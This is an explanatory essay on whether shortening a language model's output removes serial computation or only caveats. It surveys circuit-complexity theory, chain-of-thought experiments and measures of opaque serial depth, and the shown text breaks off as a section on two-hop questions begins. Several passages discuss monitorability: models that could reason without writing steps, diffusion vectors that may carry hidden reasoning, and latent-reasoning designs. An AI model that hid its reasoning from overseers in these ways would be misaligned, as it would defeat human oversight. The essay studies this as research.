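# Does shortening a language model's output remove computation or only caveats?

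## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

Large language models, which power ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies usually charge developers by the amount of text, and long replies take time to produce and read, so developers and users often ask for short ones. Researchers have found that models are sometimes less accurate when asked for short replies.

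There are two explanations for why a shortened output might be less accurate. The first is that the model uses the missing text to work out its answer, so it reaches a worse answer without it. The second is that the model reaches the same answer either way, but the short version omits the qualifications that made the long version true. The difference matters to anyone who sets a length limit, because the first problem calls for giving the model room to work before it answers, while the second calls only for an extra sentence of qualification. It also matters to people who supervise a model by reading its reasoning. If a model has to write down its steps to do a hard task, they can read those steps, but if the steps are optional, the model could do the same task without writing them down.

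### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It produces each token through a forward pass, in which the text so far goes through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the output of the layer below, and the top layer's output is used to give every possible next token a probability. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again on the longer text.

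A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another within a forward pass. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, describe a pass as a shallow circuit that a longer prompt makes wider but no deeper. A half-finished result near the top of the stack can return to the bottom for more work only if the model writes it out as a token, which the next pass reads as input. Writing a hundred tokens therefore takes a hundred passes in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) says that these models do a vast amount of work in parallel, but that unless they write as they go, they do only a limited amount of serial computation, meaning steps that must wait for one another's results.

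A chain of thought is text that a model writes on the way to an answer and can read back as it continues. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the term popular with problems such as how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. In the paper's illustration, a model that answers at once writes 27, while one that first writes 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9 gets the correct answer, 9.

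In 2022 the chain of thought was part of the reply. Many newer models write it separately, between opening and closing markers, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes. It is private reasoning if the product hides it or shows only a summary. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that developers do not receive these tokens, though the tokens take up space in the model's context and developers pay for them. On Claude 5 and later models, according to Anthropic, private reasoning is on by default and its text stays hidden unless the developer asks for a summary. The visible output is the part the user sees.

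### Four things called shortening

People use "shorter output" for at least four different changes, and a finding about one of them need not carry over to the rest.

A model with no private reasoning can write steps down only in its visible output, so limiting the length of that output also limits the model's serial computation. Many of the controlled experiments use such models.

When a model reasons privately before answering, an instruction to be brief shortens what the user sees, but the model may already have written thousands of tokens by then. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) found that terse replies made GPT-5.4 cheaper on only two of five benchmarks, because hidden reasoning makes up most of its output.

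A developer can also cut the reasoning budget, usually through an effort setting, without shortening the visible answer. With some products it is hard to know how much the model reasoned. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes an adaptive system in which Claude may reason at length on one request and not at all on the next, so switching private reasoning on does not show that the model used it.

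The last change is training with a length penalty, a term in the reward that favours shorter reasoning or shorter answers. Unlike the three changes above, it alters the model itself, so it affects even users who never asked for brevity. The model might learn to write the same steps in fewer words, to skip steps, or to stop expressing doubt, and you can't tell which from a token count alone.

### What the extra text consists of

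In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) took 500 long responses from ten models to mostly factual questions and labelled each stretch of text by hand with one of six categories. The core answer made up about 42% of the text, additional helpful information 21%, irrelevant text 18%, explanations and reasoning 11.5%, and conversational phrases such as offers of further help 5.2%. That leaves a couple of percent for repetition.

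So only about a ninth of this text looks like computation, and some of that came after the answer. But these figures apply to easy factual questions and would surely differ for mathematics. The models are also old, and much of the irrelevant text came from Microsoft's Phi-3 models.

A larger gap for this question is that the scheme has no category for caveats. A hedge would probably count as additional information, and a correction of the question might count as the core answer. When Poddar and colleagues told models to give only the minimal answer, responses became about 60% shorter and their quality scores rose, but those scores measure word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference contains no caveat, dropping one doesn't lower the score. The study is good evidence that long answers contain a lot of padding, but it doesn't show how much of the rest was needed to keep the answers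 true.

### The explanations, stated precisely

Suppose a full-length response contains a core answer and some qualifications. The lost-computation explanation is that shortening the response makes the core answer worse, because fewer tokens allow fewer reasoning steps. The lost-caveat explanation is that shortening removes only the qualifications, and a grader then scores the response lower without them.

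The first explanation, that shortening removes computation, fits multi-step arithmetic. Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 48, divides the rest equally among 8 classes, and one class then loses 3. How many pencils does that class have left? The steps give 168, 120, 15 and 12, and each step after the first needs the previous result. A model that must reply with a single number has to do all of this in very few passes. If it replies 15, adding "this may be wrong" would make the reply more honest but would not correct the answer.

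Suppose a user asks for the terms of an agreement between France and Italy that never existed. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, shows a model inventing details in reply to such a question, and says similar failures occur under instructions to be concise because a rebuttal needs more room. The reply is missing a sentence such as "I know of no such agreement" rather than any arithmetic. That sentence is short, so lack of space may not fully explain its absence. Perhaps an instruction to be brief also signals that the user wants an answer and no argument.

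Shortening an output can also improve it or have no effect, so the two explanations don't cover every case. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked each claim. About 94.5% of the claims were correct at 100 words, and 90.5% at about 500 words. When the researchers planted a false birth date in the opening sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before, so early mistakes were not causing the later ones. The shorter biographies were more accurate because they ended before the model started running out of facts it could recall reliably.

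*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a much bigger gain. On 115 problems where large models had done worse than small ones, a tight word limit raised the large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points. But Hakim chose those problems from a set of 1,485 because the large models did badly on them, so almost any change of prompt would probably have corrected some of the answers. Even on these problems, asking for only the answer worked less well than asking for a brief response, and brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

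Plain correlations between length and accuracy are even weaker evidence. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that performance was 10–50% higher in the conversations with the shortest replies, on five of six tasks. But models may write more when they are struggling, and *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) investigates such a link between long-winded answers and uncertainty. The kind of wordiness matters too. In tests of models that read both images and text, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) found that generic wordiness did not improve accuracy, while step-by-step wordiness did, though less in larger models.

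### What each explanation predicts

| What a tester looks at | If brevity removes computation | If brevity removes caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Where the loss gathers | Questions with many dependent steps | Doubtful, misleading or ill-posed questions |
| Private reasoning before the short answer | The loss shrinks | The loss remains |
| Extra tokens before the answer | Part of the loss disappears, especially if the tokens hold steps | Little changes |
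| Room for a one-sentence hedge or correction | A wrong result stays wrong | Most of the loss disappears |
| A grader who reads only a number or a letter | The loss still shows | No loss shows |

The last row is useful in practice because a grader who checks only the final number cannot penalise a missing caveat, so a lower score on such a test must have another cause. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) reports tests of this kind on three models without private reasoning. With a limit of 32 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 54.2% of the one-step problems and 7.1% of those with seven or more steps. With room to write, it solved more than 90% in every group. Only 14 problems had seven or more steps, but 294 had four to six, and the model solved 18% of those under the 32-token limit. On two multiple-choice tests that depend more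 on knowledge, written reasoning added between 0 and 4.6 points.

This is the pattern we would expect if the lost-computation explanation were correct, in the setting most favourable to it. But the longer condition gave the models both written steps and many more forward passes, and as Kurtulush acknowledges, the design cannot separate their effects.

Some cases are hard to assign to one explanation. Noticing a false premise may take several steps, in which case private reasoning could help with a misleading question by providing more computation. A hedge placed before the answer lets the model qualify what it says, but the hedge's tokens also give the model extra passes. A tester can avoid this second problem by asking for the answer first and the hedge after it.

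### The argument from position

That remedy works because most language models generate each token from only the tokens before it, so an explanation written after the answer cannot have contributed to it. Cutting the text after the answer can remove explanation, caveats and padding, but none of the computation that produced the answer.

Experiments support this. Wei and colleagues tested a version of their prompt in which the reasoning came after the answer, and it did about as well as no reasoning. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the same model give its reasoning either before or after the answer. Putting the answer first cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by up to 67% in relative terms.

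In the responses that Poddar and colleagues annotated, the core answer came at the start about 81% of the time, and in the rest it usually followed conversational phrases. Most of the extra text therefore came after the answer, so for factual questions of this sort, trimming the end of a response could hardly have removed any computation that the answer depended on.

Text before an answer could have helped produce it, but did not necessarily do so. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes this point and proposes cutting the reasoning off partway to see whether the answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) applied a similar check to small Qwen models on GSM8K. The models answered correctly 2% of the time when stopped after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three, and 56% with the whole chain. On those problems, at least, the models did not have the answer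 from the start.

In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. Accuracy was higher than with plain direct answering in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark, though on GSM8K the average gain was only about 1%, which fits the older finding of Wei and colleagues. The justification cannot have produced the gain because it comes after the answer, and a developer can even stop the model before it writes one. But the instruction to justify comes before the answer and does affect it. An instruction to "be brief" may also change the answer through its wording, independently of the text it removes. Experimenters can avoid this problem by trimming a finished response instead of comparing two prompts.

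There are also exceptions in which a model retracts its answer. If it names a politician, goes on to write where that person was born, and then withdraws the name, the later text has changed the final answer, and cutting that text would leave the error in place. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often this happens in three ordinary models of seven or eight billion parameters. For wrong answers that each model could recognise as wrong when questioned separately, the retraction rate ranged from under 2% to about a quarter. Reasoning models reverse themselves far more often, but they can do so before the visible answer begins.

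A model can also use its visible text in later computation. According to OpenAI's guide, its recent models may write visible text before and between stretches of private reasoning, and a multi-step conversation carries the visible text forward but discards the reasoning. An explanation that came too late to help with one answer may therefore help with the next. Text-diffusion models start with every position blank and fill in the whole response over many rounds instead of writing from left to right, so reasoning that appears below an answer can form before the answer does. LLaDA, a text-diffusion model that Yu and colleagues tested, lost at most 14% of its accuracy when it had to put the answer first.

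## What theory says about computing with and without written steps

The lost-computation explanation assumes that a model can do only limited serial computation in one forward pass. Theorists have made this assumption precise by comparing transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, with Boolean circuits, whose limits mathematicians have studied for decades. If a standard conjecture about circuits holds, some problems require a transformer to write steps if it is to solve them at every input size, and the number of steps must grow with the input.

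### Circuits and their depth

A Boolean circuit takes a string of bits and passes it through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware.

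A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve with constant depth and polynomial size (n² or n³ gates, say, but not 2ⁿ). Its gates may have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates let a circuit count, so TC0 contains more problems than its constant depth might suggest. He et al. list multiplication, division, sorting and parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) among them.

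NC1 circuits use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow in proportion to log n, the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1 (about 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million). NC1 contains everything in TC0. Most theorists believe it also contains problems outside TC0, but no one has proved this conjecture, TC0 ≠ NC1.

A forward pass resembles a TC0 circuit. Each layer compares every position with earlier positions, takes a weighted average of their values, and applies a small fixed function to the result. These steps require multiplying numbers, adding n of them, and dividing, all of which majority gates can do in constant depth. The number of layers does not depend on the length of the prompt, so the combined circuit for all the layers also has constant depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey proofs of this kind in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

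The result depends on how many bits the model uses for each number. Theorists usually let the bits grow in proportion to log n, which is just enough to count up to n. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that with a fixed number of bits, a forward pass falls into AC0, a smaller class that lacks majority gates and does not contain parity. Real models use a fixed number of bits. Llama 2's 16-bit format, for example, has no number between 256 and 258, so the model could not spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens. TC0 is therefore a generous estimate of what a real model could do in one forward pass on very long inputs.

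### A ball under five cups

Suppose a ball starts in position 1 under one of five cups, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap writes 3, 2, 2, 4. Each step needs only the last position and the next swap, so even a very shallow model can do it. The method works for any number of swaps, as long as the model may write one token per swap.

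Now suppose the model has to answer immediately. If it follows the ball through the swaps in order, it needs at least one layer per swap and soon runs out of layers. But it can combine swaps without knowing where the ball is. The first two swaps together move a ball from position 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, and leave positions 4 and 5 alone. The last two exchange 3 with 5 and 2 with 4. The model can work out both results at the same time. In a second round it combines them, so a ball that starts in position 1 goes to 2 and then to 4. This takes two rounds instead of four steps. Each further round doubles the number of swaps the model can handle, so a thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

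This tree of summaries is about log n levels deep, which puts the cup game in NC1. The game is a version of a standard problem, composing permutations of five objects, which David Barrington proved in 1986 to be among the hardest in NC1. If a constant-depth family of circuits could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Following one ball is no easier than following all five cups, because in Barrington's construction the combined shuffle moves either every cup or none. But with four cups, constant-depth circuits can solve the game.

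If the conjecture holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-cup game at every length without written steps. But the logarithm grows slowly, so a model with dozens of layers could have enough layers for hundreds or thousands of swaps, depending on how many each round takes.

He and colleagues measured this in small transformers, using a close relative of the cup game with 60 possible arrangements. They trained the models with the correct running result at every position, so the models had plenty of guidance. In a single pass, models with two, four and eight layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 steps, respectively. If the models used the tree fully, going from two layers to four should roughly square the number of steps, from 8 to 64. The four-layer model tracked only about 30, so the models probably found only part of the shortcut. The longest inputs had 128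 steps, which may have limited the eight-layer result.

Other serial problems have no known shortcut of this kind. One example is finding the output of the last gate in a list where each gate may use the output of any earlier one. In the cup game, a table with five entries can summarise any number of swaps, but a summary of half a circuit would have to cover every combination of values that could come in from the other half. With k incoming wires, there are 2ᵏ combinations, and nobody knows a general way to avoid this. If constant-depth circuits could evaluate every circuit, they could also solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which most theorists think is impossible.

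Another example is repeated squaring, which means squaring a number, taking the remainder after dividing by some modulus, and repeating. Cryptographers rely on the belief that, for suitable moduli, no method is faster than doing the squarings one after another. On problems like these, each extra layer would let a model do only a few more steps.

### What written steps add

How much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps depends on how many it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out the gain for chains of different lengths. The table gives the results, including a later refinement by Li and colleagues.

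| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | All regular languages, including the cup game at any length |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether writing about log n steps, where n is the input length, could add a little computational power. Li and colleagues showed that these steps add none. Suppose each token is a 0 or a 1 and the input length is 1,000, so log n is about ten. Ten tokens can form only 1,024 different chains, so a circuit can try all of them in parallel, find the one the model would have written, and take its answer. This method no longer works with a thousand tokens, because they can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains.

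A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check while reading the input once. The cup game is an example, with one state for each position of the ball. Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers can check all such patterns with about n written steps, but not with zero steps unless TC0 = NC1. Their constructions use slightly idealised transformers, in which an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the positions it selects and ignores all others.

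He and colleagues prove that running a model any constant number of times leaves it within TC0. In this theory, a fixed limit such as "answer in under 50 words" is therefore no better than a demand for an immediate answer, because neither allows more steps for bigger problems. In practice, 50 words of working can be plenty for a small problem.

Li and colleagues show that a transformer that writes T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. Their construction numbers the gates so that each comes after its inputs, and the model writes the value of one gate per token. The signal that marks each position in the text also describes the next gate. The model uses attention to fetch that gate's two inputs, and the rest of the network computes the output. Without written tokens, a fixed stack of layers can perform only a constant number of serial steps, and writing T tokens raises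 that number to about T.

### An experiment on four tasks

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel. The model adds up numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by, say, 7. The other three were composing permutations of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime below 1,000, and evaluating random circuits. The models had the same width but different numbers of layers, and they trained for up to a million steps on freshly generated problems.

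Some models learned to give only the final answer, and others learned to write the intermediate results first. The second group had more correct values to learn from during training, which alone might explain an advantage. The researchers therefore trained a control group of models to predict the same intermediate results at the input positions, without being able to write them down and read them back.

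On permutations, models that didn't write their steps scored about 20% in most settings, no better than guessing among five numbers. Only the models that wrote their steps did well. Writing steps also beat both alternatives on repeated squaring and circuit evaluation, and it helped models with few layers most. For repeated squaring, one layer was enough when the model could write its steps. On modular addition, shallow models in the control group handled inputs of moderate length.

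These results fit the theory well, with two qualifications. The cryptographers' assumption about repeated squaring requires a large modulus of a special form, so it does not strictly cover small primes. Written steps also helped on long modular additions, although in theory they aren't needed there. So besides making a solution possible, written steps may also make one easier to learn.

### How many steps particular problems need

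To know how far a chain of thought can shrink, we need lower bounds, which are proofs that no shorter chain will work. Few exist. The result about logarithmic chains implies that any problem outside TC0 needs more than about log n steps, which is a weak bound. Theorists have proved stronger bounds for simplified transformers.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, assume that each attention head attends to exactly one position. For such a model, finding the parity of n bits takes a number of written steps proportional to n. If the chain of steps were much shorter, setting some of the input bits would determine which position every head attends to and what every token in the chain is, so the remaining bits could not affect the answer. But flipping any single bit changes the parity, so the chain must be longer. Multiplication,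 finding a median, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network also need at least a proportional number of steps. These results don't depend on any unproved conjecture.

Amiri and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on parity with shortened chains that recorded only every k-th running result. This worked up to about k = 3 and failed beyond that. In a similar experiment by He and colleagues, on a task related to the cup game, only the models that wrote every running result succeeded. Too few layers can't be the reason, because a four-layer model with the right training can track about 30 steps in one pass, so it has enough layers to combine two. Training on the shortened chains evidently failed to find a solution that the model could represent.

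Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, limit a different resource, the amount of information that can pass from the earlier to the later part of the text while the model produces one token. Under this limit, three problems take a number of tokens proportional to the length of the input: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, reachability (the path question above), and finding two numbers in a list that, added to the last number, give a multiple of some m. Following a trail of pointers through a list takes only one token per hop, however long the list is.

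These theories differ on problems that look easy. A single majority gate can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, so in circuit terms that problem needs no written steps, yet it needs a long chain in the model of Tomlinson and colleagues. Parity needs a long chain in the model of Amiri and colleagues but not in that of Tomlinson and colleagues. Reachability needs one in both of these simplified models. The bounds depend on which resource each theory limits, and a real transformer matches none of these models exactly.

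Tomlinson and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on their three problems, with inputs of size 5 to 101 and 500 instances per size. With private reasoning switched off, accuracy fell quickly to chance as the inputs grew. With it on, accuracy was nearly perfect at every setting, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. The researchers then switched private reasoning off again and asked for visible reasoning of exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On the matching and reachability problems, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy even at the largest size. On the majority problem, the model often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total, so that test shows little about the effect of length.

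A length limit that works on small examples can therefore fail on larger problems of the same kind. The 200-word result also suggests that GPT-5.2's private reasoning could have been somewhat shorter without any loss.

### Reasoning tokens as variables

The theorems show that a transformer could use written tokens to store intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) tests whether a trained transformer does. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to multiply multi-digit numbers and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. Without a written chain of thought, the model had trouble multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on longer ones, but with one it was almost always right.

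The researchers then removed every token from the chains that was neither a number nor a symbol, including words such as "carry". A model trained on these stripped chains did about as well as one trained on the full chains, and sometimes better. Replacing the string of digits for each intermediate result with a single vector made almost no difference to multiplication, though it lowered accuracy by 9% on one size of grid. When they merged neighbouring results so that each step required up to three times as much computation, the model could still handle values of one or two digits but failed on nearly all larger ones.

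To test whether the model used the stored values, Zhu and colleagues replaced one intermediate number with a random one and let the model continue. Often the later steps and the final answer changed just as they would in a program. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4, for instance, the model gave 8493 × 7 as 59471 instead of 59451. The replacement had this effect less often for multiplication than for the grid. The most common failure was a shortcut. When multiplying by 1, for example, the model copied the other number and ignored the altered digits.

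This is direct evidence that written tokens can be part of a model's computation, and it also shows which ones are. Cutting the words around the numbers caused no errors, but asking for more work per step did. An instruction to be terse can therefore be harmless if the model only cuts surrounding words, but it can do harm if the model skips steps. However, the model had learned a fixed layout for two tasks with known algorithms. In ordinary prose reasoning, it is much harder to tell which tokens hold a result the model needs.

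### How far the theory supports the lost-computation explanation

The theory explains why written steps could matter for multi-step problems, and small trained models largely behave as it predicts. This is a good reason to think that shortening a model's output can remove computation, but it does not show that lost computation is the usual cause when a chatbot's short answer is wrong.

The theorems are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they may not apply to prompts of ordinary length. Chen, Peng and Wu proved, without relying on any conjecture, that a transformer with a given number of layers fails at a certain serial task once the prompt is long enough. Kurtulush calculated that, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 28 layers, the required length in tokens is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. Prompts in ordinary tests have a few hundred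 or a few thousand tokens, so the theorem cannot explain the fall in accuracy that Kurtulush measured on problems with more steps.

Most of the results also concern the worst case. If a problem lies outside TC0, every constant-depth circuit family gets some inputs wrong, but it might get nearly all the others right. For the relative of the cup game, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola showed in 2013 that random inputs are about as hard as the worst ones, and He and colleagues give their own version of the proof. Inserting random moves that cancel between neighbours makes any sequence of moves look random, so a circuit that beat guessing on random sequences could be turned into one that solves every sequence. If a slightly stronger form of the conjecture holds, accuracy on long random inputs therefore falls to one in sixty, which is chance. Nobody has a comparable proof for school word problems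 or legal questions.

The theorems also describe what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, but a real model has whatever weights training produced. Parity is in TC0, but transformers struggle to learn it on long inputs without a chain. Amiri and colleagues cite Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin's 2024 explanation that flipping any one bit changes the answer, which forces training to find a very precise setting of the weights. Training may also fail to find a solution that uses written steps, even where one exists. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that rewarding correct final answers can teach a transformer to write the steps it needs, but only with the right training data.

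Without written steps, large models can do much less than their depth would allow. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters a verbal version of their problem, which asked for the final orientation of an object after a series of rotations. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3%, even with only four rotations, and guessing would give 1.7%. With its full chain, the largest model got 62% right at four rotations. The models did just as badly without a chain on versions of the problem that lie inside TC0, so the limits of constant-depth circuits cannot explain the failure. Part of the difficulty may have been looking up each rotation in a long prompt. Results like this suggest that trained models depend on written steps more than the theorems require, which makes it more plausible that shortening the output removes computation in practice than the mathematics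 alone would suggest.

Many of the results rest on conjectures, above all TC0 ≠ NC1, which He and colleagues still described as open in September 2026. Complexity theory has moved quickly since then. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as described in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the matrix multiplication paper also contains the first proof that Boolean circuits need more than a linear number of gates to check whether all items in a list are different.

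None of these results separates TC0 from NC1. VP and VNP concern circuits that add and multiply numbers, and a constant-depth circuit can find duplicates in a list by comparing all pairs at once. The results about the cup game would become unconditional if the conjecture were proved and would fail if it were disproved. Even then, the constant-depth circuits from a disproof might be far too deep for any real model. The bounds of Amiri and colleagues and the proof that parity lies outside AC0 do not depend on the conjecture.

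Even if every conjecture were proved, the theorems would apply to families of problems, not to particular sentences. They can show that tracking a ball through n swaps takes about n written tokens, but not whether the third paragraph of a given answer contributed to the computation. The model may also write the required tokens in private reasoning, so a short visible answer is compatible with all of these bounds. Many questions people ask, such as the date of a treaty, have no chain of dependent steps that grows with the input.

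The theory covers only problems that have exactly one correct answer for every input, and a model solves them by producing that answer. None of these problems involves a doubtful fact or a question with a false premise, so the proofs don't show whether leaving out a caveat makes a short answer wrong.

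## How much serial reasoning real models can leave unwritten

The theorems about TC0 are asymptotic, so a developer can't use them to determine how much a particular model can compute between one token and the next. Researchers have studied this either by calculating an upper bound from the model's design or by giving the model hard questions and making it answer immediately.

### Measuring the depth between readable points

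*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, published in March 2026 by Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, proposes a way to calculate the bound. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. The paper measures this length in operations much smaller than layers, because it is unclear what should count as a layer in an unusual design, and some layers do more work in sequence than others.

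They first draw the model as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The circuit adds n numbers by combining them in pairs, like the swaps in the cup game, so the sum takes about log₂ n levels (three for eight numbers).

A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then turns negative results into zero, which takes two levels. Each unit in the second multiplies four numbers by weights (one level), adds the products (two levels) and turns negative results into zero (one level). The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products, which takes three levels.

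Next, the researchers mark the readable points, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. A path stops when it reaches a token, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, however long the chain of thought is.

Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the model. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a large enough lookup table could replace any computation. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function within the size limit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

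For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, at the longest inputs each accepts. Doubling the input length adds only 8 to the smaller figure and 20 to the larger. These operations are not reasoning steps, since each of the smallest model's 26 layers accounts for about 170 of them, and many are spent adding up long lists of numbers.

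Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that finds a bound in seconds, though its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of the many small sub-networks in a layer. The bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model with a similar number of active parameters. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but the mixture-of-experts model they tested had only 28 layers, which may explain part of the gap.

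Later figures from the same program show the opposite. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report a bound of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a larger version without experts. They trace the excess to a sorting step that groups tokens by expert and is later reversed. The program counts this step even though it only makes the model run faster and adds no reasoning. The finding on mixture-of-experts models is therefore still tentative, and a difference between two bounds may come from operations that add no reasoning.

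### One model with two very different depths

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, is a text-diffusion model built from that mixture-of-experts Gemma 4. It writes 256 tokens at a time, starting with random tokens and revising all of them over up to 48 rounds. Each round passes the next a draft of the text and, for each position, a vector (a list of numbers) that blends all the tokens that might go there, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

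Anyone can read the draft, but the vectors are not text. If they count as unreadable, the longest opaque path runs through all 48 rounds, and Engels and colleagues get a bound of 608,016, about 29 times the figure for the matching Gemma model. If they count as readable, the path stops after each round and the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times as high. The model and its computation are the same in both cases. (It usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the larger figure would typically be about a third as big.)

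The choice therefore depends on what the vectors contain. The researchers stripped each vector down to the tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other tokens. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests didn't fall, so the model evidently didn't need the discarded detail. On 800 prompts from real chatbot users, more than 85% of the tokens left matched or resembled a word in the final text at or near the same position, even in the first rounds.

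This is fairly good evidence that the vectors mostly hold guesses about the coming text. But the evidence is an average, so the vectors might still carry hidden reasoning on particular problems. In one example, the researchers asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and then replaced it. Someone reading only the finished text would have missed a step that the answer depended on.

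### A rule for what counts as readable

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which points in a model's computation count as readable. The rule is meant to let developers decide this before they train a model, when no one can yet test what its internal states contain, so it is based on where an output comes from. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce the outputs there by imitating text or other material that people understand, and if the developers have since neither added new kinds of output nor changed the model to treat those outputs as a code for something else.

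Under this rule DiffusionGemma counts as deep because it takes blends of several tokens as input, and these don't occur in ordinary text. LLaDA, the text-diffusion model in the experiment on answering before reasoning, counts as shallow because it passes only tokens from round to round. The rule treats ordinary tokens as readable even if training included a harsh length penalty or turned the model's reasoning into gibberish, so a low figure doesn't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning.

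Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely more on judgement. They suggest checking whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate state, or asking how far training optimised that state to look like human language. The first check would catch gibberish, but it can't be run until the model exists.

The newer method also allows more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. These gates lower the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model from 4,490 to 1,954, so depths from the two methods can't be compared.

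No open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000 by the newer count. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will double only every three to four years if past trends continue. A change of design could raise it much faster. In an experimental system called COCONUT, the model feeds its final internal state back into its first layer instead of writing a token, so a thousand such steps multiply the depth by a thousand. Limiting how much text such a model writes would not limit its serial computation.

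### Chains of facts

The bounds show how much depth a model has, and tests without written reasoning measure how much of it the model can use. For example, to answer which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the second step depends on the first.

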